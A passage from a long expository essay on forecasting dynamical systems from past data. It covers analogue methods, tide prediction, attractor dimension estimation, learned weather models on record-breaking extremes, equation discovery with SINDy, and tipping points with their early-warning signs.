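The same article tests the method on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. In autumn 2014, forecasters were unsure whether one was about to start. The author compared the previous 13 months of sea surface temperatures with every year since 1950 and picked the six closest cases. Three had stayed neutral through the following winter, and three had become moderate El Niños. For the coming January, the six cases gave temperatures between 0.3°C below normal and 1.4°C above it. That range was somewhat narrower than six random years would give, but wider than the range from the best available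 models. Reliable records covered only about 60 years, and El Niño occurred in only some of them.

One way to find better analogues is to match the weather over a smaller area. Van den Dool found that the weather within about 900 kilometres of a given point usually has several good analogues, and used them to make 12-hour forecasts. The amount of disagreement among the analogues was also a good guide to the forecast's accuracy. The drawback is that weather from outside a small area soon moves in.

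A forecaster can also build an analogue instead of searching for one. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, a page from a climate research institute, describes a method that adds past sea temperature patterns together in the proportions that best reproduce the present. The method compares only the five leading patterns of variation in the world's sea surface temperatures, over four successive three-month periods. The forecast combines what followed each past pattern in the same proportions. This works only if a combination of patterns develops into the same combination of what followed each one. A plain search for a past match does not need that assumption about the ocean.

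Researchers still use analogues to study how predictable a system is. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) uses a recording of turbulent velocity as its database, with about 10.5 million samples taken over 419 seconds. The study uses a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each state, because there may be no past states within a fixed distance. The search therefore always finds neighbours, but they can be far from the state.

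### Why tides are easy

Tides are the main success of forecasting from past records. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote down the governing equations long ago, but solving them for a real port requires details of the coast and sea floor that are only partly known and hard to handle numerically. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin and George Darwin, a son of Charles, instead described the water level as a sum of regular oscillations:

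h(t) = h(0) + Σ A(k) cos(ω(k)t + φ(k))

Here h(0) is the average level. The frequencies ω(k) come from the known motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The sizes A(k) and timings φ(k) depend on the port, so Kelvin and Darwin estimated them from its past tides. Ten or twenty oscillations were enough for good predictions. Using twenty means estimating only 41 numbers from the record: the average level, twenty sizes and twenty timings. Ports did the sums with mechanical computers made of gears and pulleys until digital computers replaced them in the twentieth century.

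Tides are chaotic. Their full attractor dimension must be enormous, because a complete description of the water would include countless small eddies. But those eddies barely affect the water level, and researchers who applied delay embedding to tide records found an effective dimension of only three to four. At dimension four, a 10% match takes about 10,000 observations, or 14 months of hourly readings.

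Cecconi and colleagues count tide prediction as a success for forecasting from the past, but it was partly due to astronomy, which gave Kelvin and Darwin the tidal frequencies, so they did not have to discover them from the data. They also did not search for analogues.

Coarse-graining means describing a system without its small, fast parts. Cecconi and colleagues showed how this lowers the effective dimension by simulating another of Lorenz's toy models of the atmosphere. It had five large, slow variables, each coupled to ten variables that moved about ten times faster and were 20, 50 or 100 times smaller, depending on the run. The attractor dimension was about 10 when they looked for very close matches, but the effective dimension fell to about 3 when they accepted differences as large as the fast variables. For a 10% match, this reduces the number of observations needed from around ten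 billion to around a thousand.

These rough matches are useless for forecasting the fast variables, but good enough for the slow ones. Errors also grow about ten times more slowly at this scale, so the forecasts stay accurate for longer. The method works only if the fast variables have little influence on the slow ones. If a small, fast event could completely change the course of the slow variables, a forecaster who ignored it would match states that have very different futures.

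### Attractors that were not there

A forecaster would like to know the attractor's dimension before collecting data. In 1983 Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published a way to estimate it from recorded data. Their method calculates C(ε), the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other. This share grows as ε^D, where D is the dimension, so the slope of a graph of log C against log ε gives D.

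The method is easy to run on any record, and researchers in the 1980s ran it on many. Nicolis and Nicolis (1984), in *Is there a climatic attractor?*, used isotopes in deep-sea cores as a record of the past million years of climate. They argued that key properties of the climate could be found "solely from time series data", and reported a low-dimensional attractor. If they had been right, a few variables would have been enough to describe the climate over that period.

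Grassberger himself disagreed in *Do climatic attractors exist?* (1986), where he reported no sign of such an attractor in either the global climate of the past one to two million years or a local record covering 7,000 years. The global record consisted of 5,000-year averages, so it had only 200 to 400 points. By one published rule of thumb, estimating a dimension of D takes 42^D points, so 400 points are enough for a dimension of about 1.6.

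A short record gives a low estimate of dimension for any system. A record of N points has about N²/2 pairs, so the smallest nonzero value of C, the share of pairs closer than ε, is about 2/N². If a researcher measures the slope over a tenfold range of ε, C can change by a factor of at most about N²/2, so the slope cannot be much more than 2 log₁₀ N. For 200 points, this ceiling is 4.6. Even pure noise, which has no low-dimensional attractor, would give an estimate below that.

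Longer records do not always solve the problem. Popovich ran one estimation procedure on pure noise and got a dimension of about 8 for every record length from 1,000 to 16,000 points. He attributes this to the ceiling, but the ceiling rises from 6 to 8.4 over that range while the estimate did not change. The procedure's settings seem a likelier explanation. Random signals that drift slowly can also mislead. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* notes that some of them have a finite, fractional dimension, as a chaotic system would. Popovich measured 1.4 for one such signal.

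Surrogate data tests can catch these mistakes. A surrogate is an artificial record that shares chosen statistics with the real one but is otherwise random. To make one, the researcher splits the real record into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave, shifts each by a random amount, and adds them back together. The result keeps the rhythms of the original but loses any more complicated rule linking one value to the next. If a surrogate also seems to have a low-dimensional attractor, the original estimate is not evidence that the real system has one. According to *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, Grassberger did something similar with the climate record, using a simple random process to produce a series that mimicked its properties.

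Testing a record against many surrogates gives a measure of confidence. In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz made 99 surrogates of a monthly climate index linked to El Niño, covering 1866 to 1994. They then forecast the index and each surrogate from its own analogues. If the real record were a random series of the same kind, it would have the smallest error of all 100 only one time in 100. It did not, so the test gave no evidence of a nonlinear rule. Schreiber and Schmitz still thought the climate was more likely to follow nonlinear rules than to be random, but that a single monthly index captures too little of it for those rules to show.

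Popovich's scrambled records were surrogates too. A record passes his test if the forecast error at least doubles when surrogates replace it. The chaotic laser passes and the monthly sunspot counts fail. The laser's estimated dimension of 2.0 is also well below the ceiling of 8 for its 10,093 points. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s used estimates like the one for sunspots to claim that the Sun had a low-dimensional attractor, but later withdrew the claims. Sunspots may still have some nonlinear structure. In *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*, adding a nonlinear term improved the fit to annual sunspot numbers but not to their surrogates.

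### Estimating the state instead of waiting for it

Popovich also compares searching for analogues with state estimation, which uses the same record differently. A state estimator keeps a guess at the hidden state. At each step it moves the guess forward with an approximate rule of change, compares the result with the new measurement, and corrects the guess by some fraction of the difference. Engineers call this fraction the gain. The best-known estimator of this kind is the Kalman filter, which navigation systems use to track a vehicle's position.

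Popovich measured the average wait for a match to each of 40 reference states, using five-value delay vectors from the Lorenz system. The wait was 222 steps for a match within a fifth of a standard deviation, 607 steps for a tenth and 1,636 steps for a twentieth, so each halving of the tolerance multiplied the wait by about 2.7. The theoretical factor is 4.1 for an attractor dimension of 2.05. Popovich attributes gaps like this to the limited length of his simulations and his sampling method. In longer runs with smaller tolerances, the measured exponents were 1.8 and 1.96, which are closer to the theory.

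For the estimator, he fitted a linear rule to the same delay vectors and counted the steps until the gain settled. The gain came within 1% of its final value after 49 steps and within one part in a million after 107. After the start, each extra digit of precision took about 18 more steps. With analogues, each extra digit should in theory multiply the wait by 112.

At a tolerance of one in a million, Popovich compares the estimator's 107 steps with a wait of two trillion steps for an analogue and reports a ratio of 19 billion. The comparison is not like for like, as Popovich acknowledges, because the tolerance is the distance between two states for analogues but the error in the gain for the estimator. A gain accurate to one part in a million does not mean that the state estimate is that accurate. The 107 steps also leave out the data he needed to fit the rule.

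The figure of two trillion steps comes from the theoretical formula, (10^6)^2.05, with its constant set to one, so it isn't a measurement either. Extending the trend in the three measured waits would give about ten billion steps, although that trend probably steepens at small tolerances. The ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of several hundred, even before accounting for the mismatch in tolerances.

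The difference in scaling is more believable, since it follows from well-established results about both methods. An estimator can use every new measurement to correct its estimate, whereas an analogue search has to wait until the system returns close to an earlier state. But the estimator needs an approximate rule that works near the current state. A linear rule is accurate only locally for a system like Lorenz's, and for a random process there may be no low-dimensional rule to fit. An estimator also cannot extend the forecast past the limit set by chaos.

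## Can learned models forecast well without the equations?

Neural networks trained on past weather now forecast the global atmosphere more accurately, on many standard measures, than the physics-based models that weather services have refined for decades. The networks are not given the equations of fluid motion, and they learn from only about 40 years of records. Forecasting by searching past records for a close match to the current state of the whole atmosphere would take far more data than anyone could collect. Weather is therefore the strongest case for replacing a mechanistic model with a data-driven one.

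### How a learned weather model works

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (called a reanalysis) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Centre produces it through state estimation, using measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations to correct the predictions of a physics-based model. The physics model supplies values for places and quantities that nobody measured.

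Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, describe how three well-known learned models use these data. One of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, works on a global grid with a quarter of a degree between points. At each point it uses six quantities at 37 levels of the atmosphere and five more at the surface, so one state holds about 236 million numbers. In outline, training adjusts the weights until the network F turns each recorded state X into a good approximation of the state six hours later:

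X(t + 6 hours) ≈ F(X(t))

To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each output back into the network, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and errors build up along the way. FuXi, from Fudan University, limits this build-up by using three separately tuned networks for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can cover ten days in ten 24-hour steps.

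GraphCast's training years, 1979 to 2019, contain about 60,000 states at six-hour intervals, far too few to find a close match for the whole atmosphere. But over six hours the air in one place responds mostly to the air around it, and the same physical laws hold everywhere. A network can therefore learn one local rule and use it at all of its million or so grid points, so each state supplies about a million examples of that rule. Many of these examples are near-duplicates, because neighbouring points have similar weather, but together they still hold far more information than 60,000 examples of the whole atmosphere would. The network can then forecast a global pattern that has never occurred, as long as it is made up of familiar local ones. The network also has to learn how regions of the atmosphere affect one another, unlike the 20 pendulums, which an observer can film one at a time.

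These models still depend on physics in other ways. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that developers train and evaluate them on reanalyses, that the starting conditions for each forecast generally come from a physics-based system, and that forecasts about a month ahead often take physics-based forecasts as inputs. It concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". The first models that forecast directly from observations are appearing, but most of the successes so far show only that a network can replace the forecasting step, which is one part of producing a forecast.

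Some forecasters combine learned and physics-based models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on the floods in North China in July 2023. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain only three days ahead when it took the surrounding weather from a global physics-based model, but 8.5 days ahead when it used Pangu-Weather, a learned model, instead.

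### Weather that breaks records

A physics-based model solves the same equations whether or not a temperature has occurred before, but a network has only its training examples and might fail when the weather goes beyond them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid point and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can count many times because it covers many grid points.

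The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast, across all the weather of 2020. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecast was made). The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data and called it a structural problem with extrapolation.

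Part of that pattern would appear even in a perfect forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give the argument. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each issue a single number, and training that penalises squared error teaches a network to issue the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best available information makes tomorrow's temperature equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and the local record is 41°C. The ideal average forecast is 40°C. On the days when the record falls, the outcome is 42 or 44°C, so the forecast is 3°C too low on average. If we look only at days above 43°C, it is 4°C too low. In general, for an ideal average forecast μ, an outcome Z and a threshold u, the expected error on the selected days is

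b(u) = μ − E[Z | Z > u]

This is negative whenever the outcome could fall on either side of u, and raising u either leaves it unchanged or makes it more negative. So an underestimate that grows with the margin does not by itself show that there is a cap.

Selecting days by their outcome can also reward bad forecasts. In the same example, always forecasting 44°C gives a typical (root mean square) error of 1.4°C on the record days, against 3.2°C for the ideal average forecast. Over all days, the constant forecast has an error of 4.9°C and the ideal one 2.8°C. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. HRES does not exaggerate like this, but it is a single simulated future, so it keeps extremes that averaging smooths out. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that HRES was warmer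 than the average of the Centre's own physics-based simulations in more than 80% of heat records. That average would therefore also look poor beside HRES on those days, although it comes from the same equations.

Zhang and colleagues ran checks that avoid the dilemma. In one, they kept only the cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. The selection effect therefore cannot account for all of their results.

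Another part of the disagreement comes from which data are treated as the true weather. Zhang and colleagues mostly judged each learned model against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states, which is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, judging every model against the same reference. On two-day forecasts of heat records in ERA5, the typical error measured against ERA5 was 1.42°C for GraphCast and 2.27°C for HRES. Measured against the HRES starting states, the errors were 1.40°C and 0.87°C respectively. Each model therefore beat the other when judged against the data most closely tied to it. For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records with either reference, so the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in the learned models' wind forecasts is harder to dismiss.

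To compare the models fairly, Biegert and colleagues instead used one statistical method to convert every model's single-number forecasts into probabilities for a range of outcomes, then scored the probabilities given to extremes. Forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. A forecast that is always too mild can still be informative if it rises reliably before extreme weather. However, the conversion used the same data as the scoring, so a forecaster could not expect results quite as good on future weather.

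### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A newer kind of learned model avoids the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible futures. If 8 of 50 simulations break the record, the forecast chance of a record is 16%. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such systems, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The test covered land in 2022 and took the existing records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021.

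They measured how far a value went beyond the record r in units of s, the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. The threshold for a depth k is then u = r + ks for heat or wind, and the score for one forecast is

S(u) = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − H(z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and H(z) is 0 when z is below the observed value and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The average includes every day, so it penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

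Two days ahead, the four learned systems scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the heat record, and 55 to 62% better at a depth of two. For cold, the advantage was 34 to 41% at the record and 20 to 42% at a depth of two. Ten days ahead, the advantage at the heat record was only 2 to 10%. Results for wind were more mixed. Three of the systems did better than the physics-based ensemble at the record, but ten days ahead and at a depth of two, only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead. GenCast-mini, a small version of a larger model, was worse on wind throughout.

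The heat result at a depth of two is based on only 28 combinations of place and time, some probably from the same heatwaves. Much of the gain came from days when no record was broken. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, while the learned systems ranged from predicting it less often than it occurred to about two and a half times as often. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The cold result is better evidence of skill on real extremes, because all four learned systems did better than the physics-based ensemble on the cold that did occur at that depth.

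Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles on heat in the same year, but used the HRES starting states as the reference. They found that 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every simulation in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. They concluded that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues had found that it predicted far too many very deep ones. The two teams used different depths and reference data, and some of the learned models' apparent advantage in *Beyond the record* may come from a mismatch between ERA5 and the physics model's own climate. But the learned ensembles also did better in Wessel and colleagues' test, where the reference came from the physics-based system, and weather station measurements confirmed the result. The claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond a local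 record therefore no longer holds for heat.

Simple statistical correction also helped the physics-based ensemble. After Wessel and colleagues adjusted it using its past errors, only 9 to 16% of records exceeded every possible outcome it gave, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. It still did worse than WeatherNext 2 on the scores that also count false alarms.

In tropical cyclone forecasting, faults in the training data can look like failures of extrapolation. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, but underestimated the strongest winds. ERA5 underestimates peak winds in cyclones, and the learned models stayed close to its range of wind speeds even after further training on the Centre's newer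 data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. The better data fixed much of the problem, and the system's intensity forecasts were better than those of specialised regional models.

### When is an extreme event new to the model?

A temperature can break the record in one town and be ordinary somewhere else. A global model applies much the same rule everywhere, so it may have learned from many examples elsewhere of weather that is new to that town. The atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without any single value being a record, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out.

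Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how removing strong cyclones from an AI weather model's training data affects its forecasts of them, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024). A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is missing from the record. The team trained several versions of the model, FourCastNet, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Others had no cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, either worldwide or in one ocean basin (the North Atlantic or the western Pacific). The team then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

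The version that had seen no strong cyclones anywhere could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When strong storms were missing from the training data for only one basin, the model could use some of what it had learned from storms elsewhere. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual overall scores would not have revealed that one of them would fail on the most dangerous storms.

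Dubai's rainfall in 2024 fits this account. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that GraphCast and the European Centre's own learned model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The researchers who studied the case attributed this to similar storms in other regions, an effect they call translocation, as in the title of *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. In the terms used for analogues, Dubai's past contained no good match, but other regions had useful partial matches.

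Going beyond every example in the training data is harder, though it may not always be impossible. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, a network that generates rainfall patterns. Its developers withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the network the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and instructed it to generate an extreme one. Many of the 32 versions it generated of each storm went beyond the limits of the training data. This task is easier than the one Sun and colleagues set, because the network did not have to predict whether an extreme storm was coming. The result still shows that a network can produce values larger than any in its training data.

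### Finding the equation in the data

Forecasters can also use data to look for the mechanism itself. In 2016 Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It assumes that the rule of change is a sum of a few terms from a longer list, or library, that the researcher has chosen. For a one-metre pendulum that swings up to 57° (one radian) either way, the method works as follows:

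1. Record the angle θ at regular intervals and estimate the angular acceleration θ″ from successive readings.
2. Choose a library, for example θ, θ³ and sin θ.
3. Find the coefficients that best fit θ″ = aθ + bθ³ + c sin θ over the whole record.
4. Set the smallest coefficients to zero, fit the others again, and repeat until the list of terms stops changing.

With exact data, a and b come out as zero and c as −9.81, which is −g/ℓ for this rod. The resulting equation is the one derived from Newton's laws, and it holds for swings of any size.

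If the researcher leaves sin θ out of the library, the best fit is roughly θ″ = −9.8θ + 1.5θ³, which agrees with the true acceleration to within about 1% over the recorded swings. Tests on more swings of that size would not expose the mistake. But if someone raises the rod to 160° and lets go, the equation predicts that the pendulum will accelerate upwards at about 5 radians per second squared, when it actually accelerates downwards at 3.4.

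Even when the library contains the right terms, small measurement errors can hide which terms belong in the equation. At 5°, for example, θ and sin θ differ by only 0.13%. Estimating acceleration from the measured angles magnifies the errors. If each angle is off by about 0.001 radians and the readings are a tenth of a second apart, the estimated acceleration is off by about 0.24 radians per second squared.

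The method also needs suitable variables. For the Lorenz system, a library might contain a constant, the three variables, and all their squares and products. That gives ten terms per equation, or 30 coefficients across the three equations, of which the true equations use seven. SINDy can find those seven from good records of x, y and z. If only x is recorded, there is no such short list to find, because the rate of change of x depends on y. So the researcher has to know what to measure and roughly what kind of terms to expect, which is already part of a mechanistic model.

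### Good forecasts without the rule

A neural network needs no such list, but nobody can read a law from its weights, and its accuracy may come from something much simpler than learning one. Zhang and Gilpin compared their copying program with six time-series foundation models, which can forecast a new record without further training. In each test, a program received 512 past values from one of the 135 chaotic systems and predicted the next 300. Copying gave smaller errors than all six models and used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos, the best of the standard transformer networks.

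Copying also did best at matching the long-run shape of the attractor, even though a program that keeps copying the same stretch produces a motion that repeats forever, which a chaotic system never does. It did well because a long enough stretch of the true record has nearly the right statistics. Several of the foundation models did worse because their forecasts drifted towards the average and lost the oscillations. Copying was also among the top three methods on every measure for simulated turbulence, heart recordings, electronic circuits and coupled oscillators. Matching the copying program's performance is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the system's rule. Zhang and Gilpin suggest tests that copying cannot pass, such as inferring an unrecorded parameter.

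Planetary motion allows a stricter test because we know the law. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen, but its force predictions did not follow this law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes using a program to search for a formula that fit those predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, the program produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and so independent of distance. The same procedure produced Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

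The same study includes a network that had learned to play legal moves in Othello. When the researchers trained it further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the legal moves on that board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest of the state. Similarly, a record of z in the Lorenz system is enough to forecast z but not to tell which lobe the system is on.

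In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

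When a network was given 100 past positions of a planet, researchers could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. With two past positions, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough in principle because they give the planet's location and velocity, which is all one needs to apply Newton's law. The network with the longer history seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. It also forecast more accurately, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two.

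Reading a quantity from a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it. In these simulations the sun's pull depended only on the planet's position, so the network might have represented the force without calculating with it. Liu and colleagues also did not test their claim that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar conditions, though there is a simple reason to expect it. If a passing star knocked a planet onto a new orbit, most of the 100 earlier positions would lie on the old ellipse, but a rule based on the force would need only two positions on the new orbit to continue forecasting.

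## What happens when a system enters a regime absent from the data?

A record-breaking heatwave is outside the range of past temperatures, but the same atmosphere produces it under the same physical laws. A system can also enter a new regime, where it behaves in a qualitatively different way. This can happen when a disturbance pushes its state somewhere the record never reached, or when a condition that used to be steady changes. One short equation is enough to show both:

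dx/dt = p + x − x³

Here x is the state, and p is a control parameter, which is a condition set from outside, such as the flow of nutrients into a lake.

### One record, several possible rules

When p = 0, x stays constant if it starts at −1, 0 or 1. It moves to 1 from any other positive value and to −1 from any other negative value. The system therefore has two attractors, −1 and 1. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it.

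Suppose every record starts from a positive x. Then x never becomes negative, and the records fit the rule x − x³ perfectly. They also fit other rules that equal x − x³ at positive x but differ at negative x:

| Rate of change at negative x | What happens from a negative start |
| --- | --- |
| x − x³ | x settles at −1 |
| x − x³/4 | x settles at −2 |
| x + x³ | x falls without limit |

All three rules have the same value, slope and curvature at 0. More records from positive starts, however precise, can't distinguish them, and all three would pass any test on new positive starts.

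A forecaster can predict behaviour at negative x from data at positive x by assuming that the rate of change has the form a + bx + cx² + dx³. The rates at any four different positive values of x then determine the coefficients. But if x stays at 1 throughout the record, the forecaster learns only that a + b + c + d = 0, which is not enough to determine them.

In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for systems with several attractors. They call a problem strictly learnable if every model that is right in the basins with data is also right in the basins without data. If the forecaster assumes only that the rule has a continuous first derivative, the problem is generally not strictly learnable, because infinitely many rules have zero error where there are data and an error of at least some fixed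 size elsewhere.

They also proved a more hopeful result for methods such as SINDy. If the researcher's list of terms contains the right ones, a single trajectory from one basin is enough to find the rule everywhere, unless the trajectory satisfies an equation made from the listed terms. For example, a trajectory that stays at x = 1 is not enough, because it satisfies x − 1 = 0.

The negative theorem shows that wrong rules can fit the data, but a network's training might still favour the right one. Göring and colleagues tested this on the Duffing system:

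dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10

The system behaves like a ball rolling with friction over ground with two dips, at x = −3.16 and x = 3.16. Researchers trained three types of network, 50 times each, on four trajectories that ended in the same dip. The networks reproduced those trajectories but failed on ones that led to the other dip. For one type, the researchers also tried adding more data from the first dip, which did not help. All three types learned both dips when the data covered both. SINDy, which builds equations from a list of candidate terms, found both dips from data on only one when its list included the cubic term.

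Training therefore favoured the wrong rules. With the usual small random weights, one of the network types had a single resting state before training. Göring and colleagues also took 20 networks that had learned both basins and trained them further on data from only one. The networks' error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while their error in the first hardly changed. Researchers may have overlooked this problem because they seldom test for it. In 59 papers on learning dynamics from data, Göring and colleagues counted only three uses of systems with several attractors.

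### How a slow change causes a jump

Now suppose that x is at the lower resting state and someone slowly raises p. The resting state moves up gradually:

| p | Lower resting state | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.000 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.946 | 1.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.630 | 0.19 |

At p = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the lower resting state meets the unstable one at x = −0.577 and both disappear. x then jumps to the only remaining resting state, near 1.15. A bifurcation is a change in the number or type of a system's attractors as a parameter varies, and this type is called a fold. A tipping point is a bifurcation or other threshold beyond which a small further change causes a large shift. Lowering p to 0.38 again does not bring x back, because the upper resting state exists until p falls below −0.385. This dependence on the system's history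 is called hysteresis.

A forecaster who has the resting state x for p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 might fit a cubic curve through the four points. The curve matches the true resting state to within about 0.001 over that range. At p = 0.4 it predicts −0.66, but the true value is 1.16, and tests within the recorded range would not reveal the problem.

If the forecaster instead fits p as a cubic function of x, the same four points give p = x³ − x. That curve peaks at p = 0.385, exactly where the jump occurs. The forecaster cannot tell from the four points alone whether to fit p as a function of x or x as a function of p. Even with the successful fit, errors of 0.001 in the resting states could shift the predicted tipping point by more than 0.1.

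### Early-warning signs

The table's last column suggests another way to see the jump coming. After a small disturbance, x returns to its resting state x* at the rate

r = 3x*² − 1

so a displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt). At p = 0.2 it takes about 0.8 time units to shrink by a factor of e, and at p = 0.38 about 5.3. This is critical slowing down. An observer can detect it without disturbing the system, provided that small random disturbances already do so. As recovery slows, the disturbances pile up and successive values become more alike. Between p = 0.2 and p = 0.38, the variance of x rises about sevenfold, and the correlation between values one time unit apart rises from 0.27 to 0.83.

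Near a fold, r² falls roughly in a straight line as p rises. Extending the line through the values at p = 0.2 and 0.3 to zero puts the tipping point at 0.373, close to the true 0.385. The forecaster has to assume that a fold is coming, but doesn't need to know the cubic equation.

The method works best when p changes slowly, the disturbances are small, and the recorded quantity reflects the part of the system that is slowing down. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that even before a fold, the warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studies one system driving another and finds cases where warning signs appear in the driving system but not in the driven one.

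Random disturbances can also cause a jump while the resting state is still stable. In *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) analyse this same cubic equation with added noise and distinguish the recovery rate from the height of the barrier that noise must push x over to reach the other state. Near the fold, the recovery rate shrinks as the square root of the remaining distance in p, and the barrier as that distance to the power of 3/2. Between p = 0.2 and p = 0.38, the recovery rate falls sevenfold and the barrier more than 200-fold.

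If p stays at 0.2 and the noise strength is 0.1, a standard approximation called Kramers' formula gives an average wait of about 70 million time units before x jumps. At a noise strength of 0.2, the average wait is about 350. In both cases the recovery rate stays at 1.32 until the jump, so there is no slowing down to detect.

A system can also tip because its resting states move too fast. Suppose p stays at 0.2 while all the resting states slide downwards together at speed v. Relative to them, x obeys the original equation with p + v in place of p. So if v is greater than 0.185, x can't keep up with the lower resting state and ends up following the upper one, even though the lower state never disappears or becomes less stable. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) found that in this type of tipping, variance and correlation rise only some time after the resting state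 is moving fastest. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) notes that there may be no sign before the jump when noise and fast change combine.

False alarms are possible too. Chekroun and Lucarini simulated a two-variable system whose recovery rates never changed. As they varied a parameter that lets disturbances grow briefly before fading, the variance rose about a thousandfold and the correlation between successive readings reached 0.9997. These warning signs were stronger than those a real fold produces. Some field results have also been disappointing, such as those in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of collapsing honey bee colonies.

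### Networks that receive the control parameter

Early-warning signs don't tell a forecaster what the system will do after it tips. Some neural networks can predict this as well as the tipping point. The best-studied are reservoir computers, networks of typically several hundred to a few thousand nodes with fixed random connections. At each step, the node values r change according to

r(next) = (1 − α)r + α tanh(Ar + Bu + Cp)

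where u is the latest measurement, p is the control parameter, α sets how quickly the nodes respond, and A, B and C are fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the final weights, which turn the node values into a prediction of the next measurement. With each prediction fed back in as u, the forecaster can run the reservoir at a value of p that never occurred in the data.

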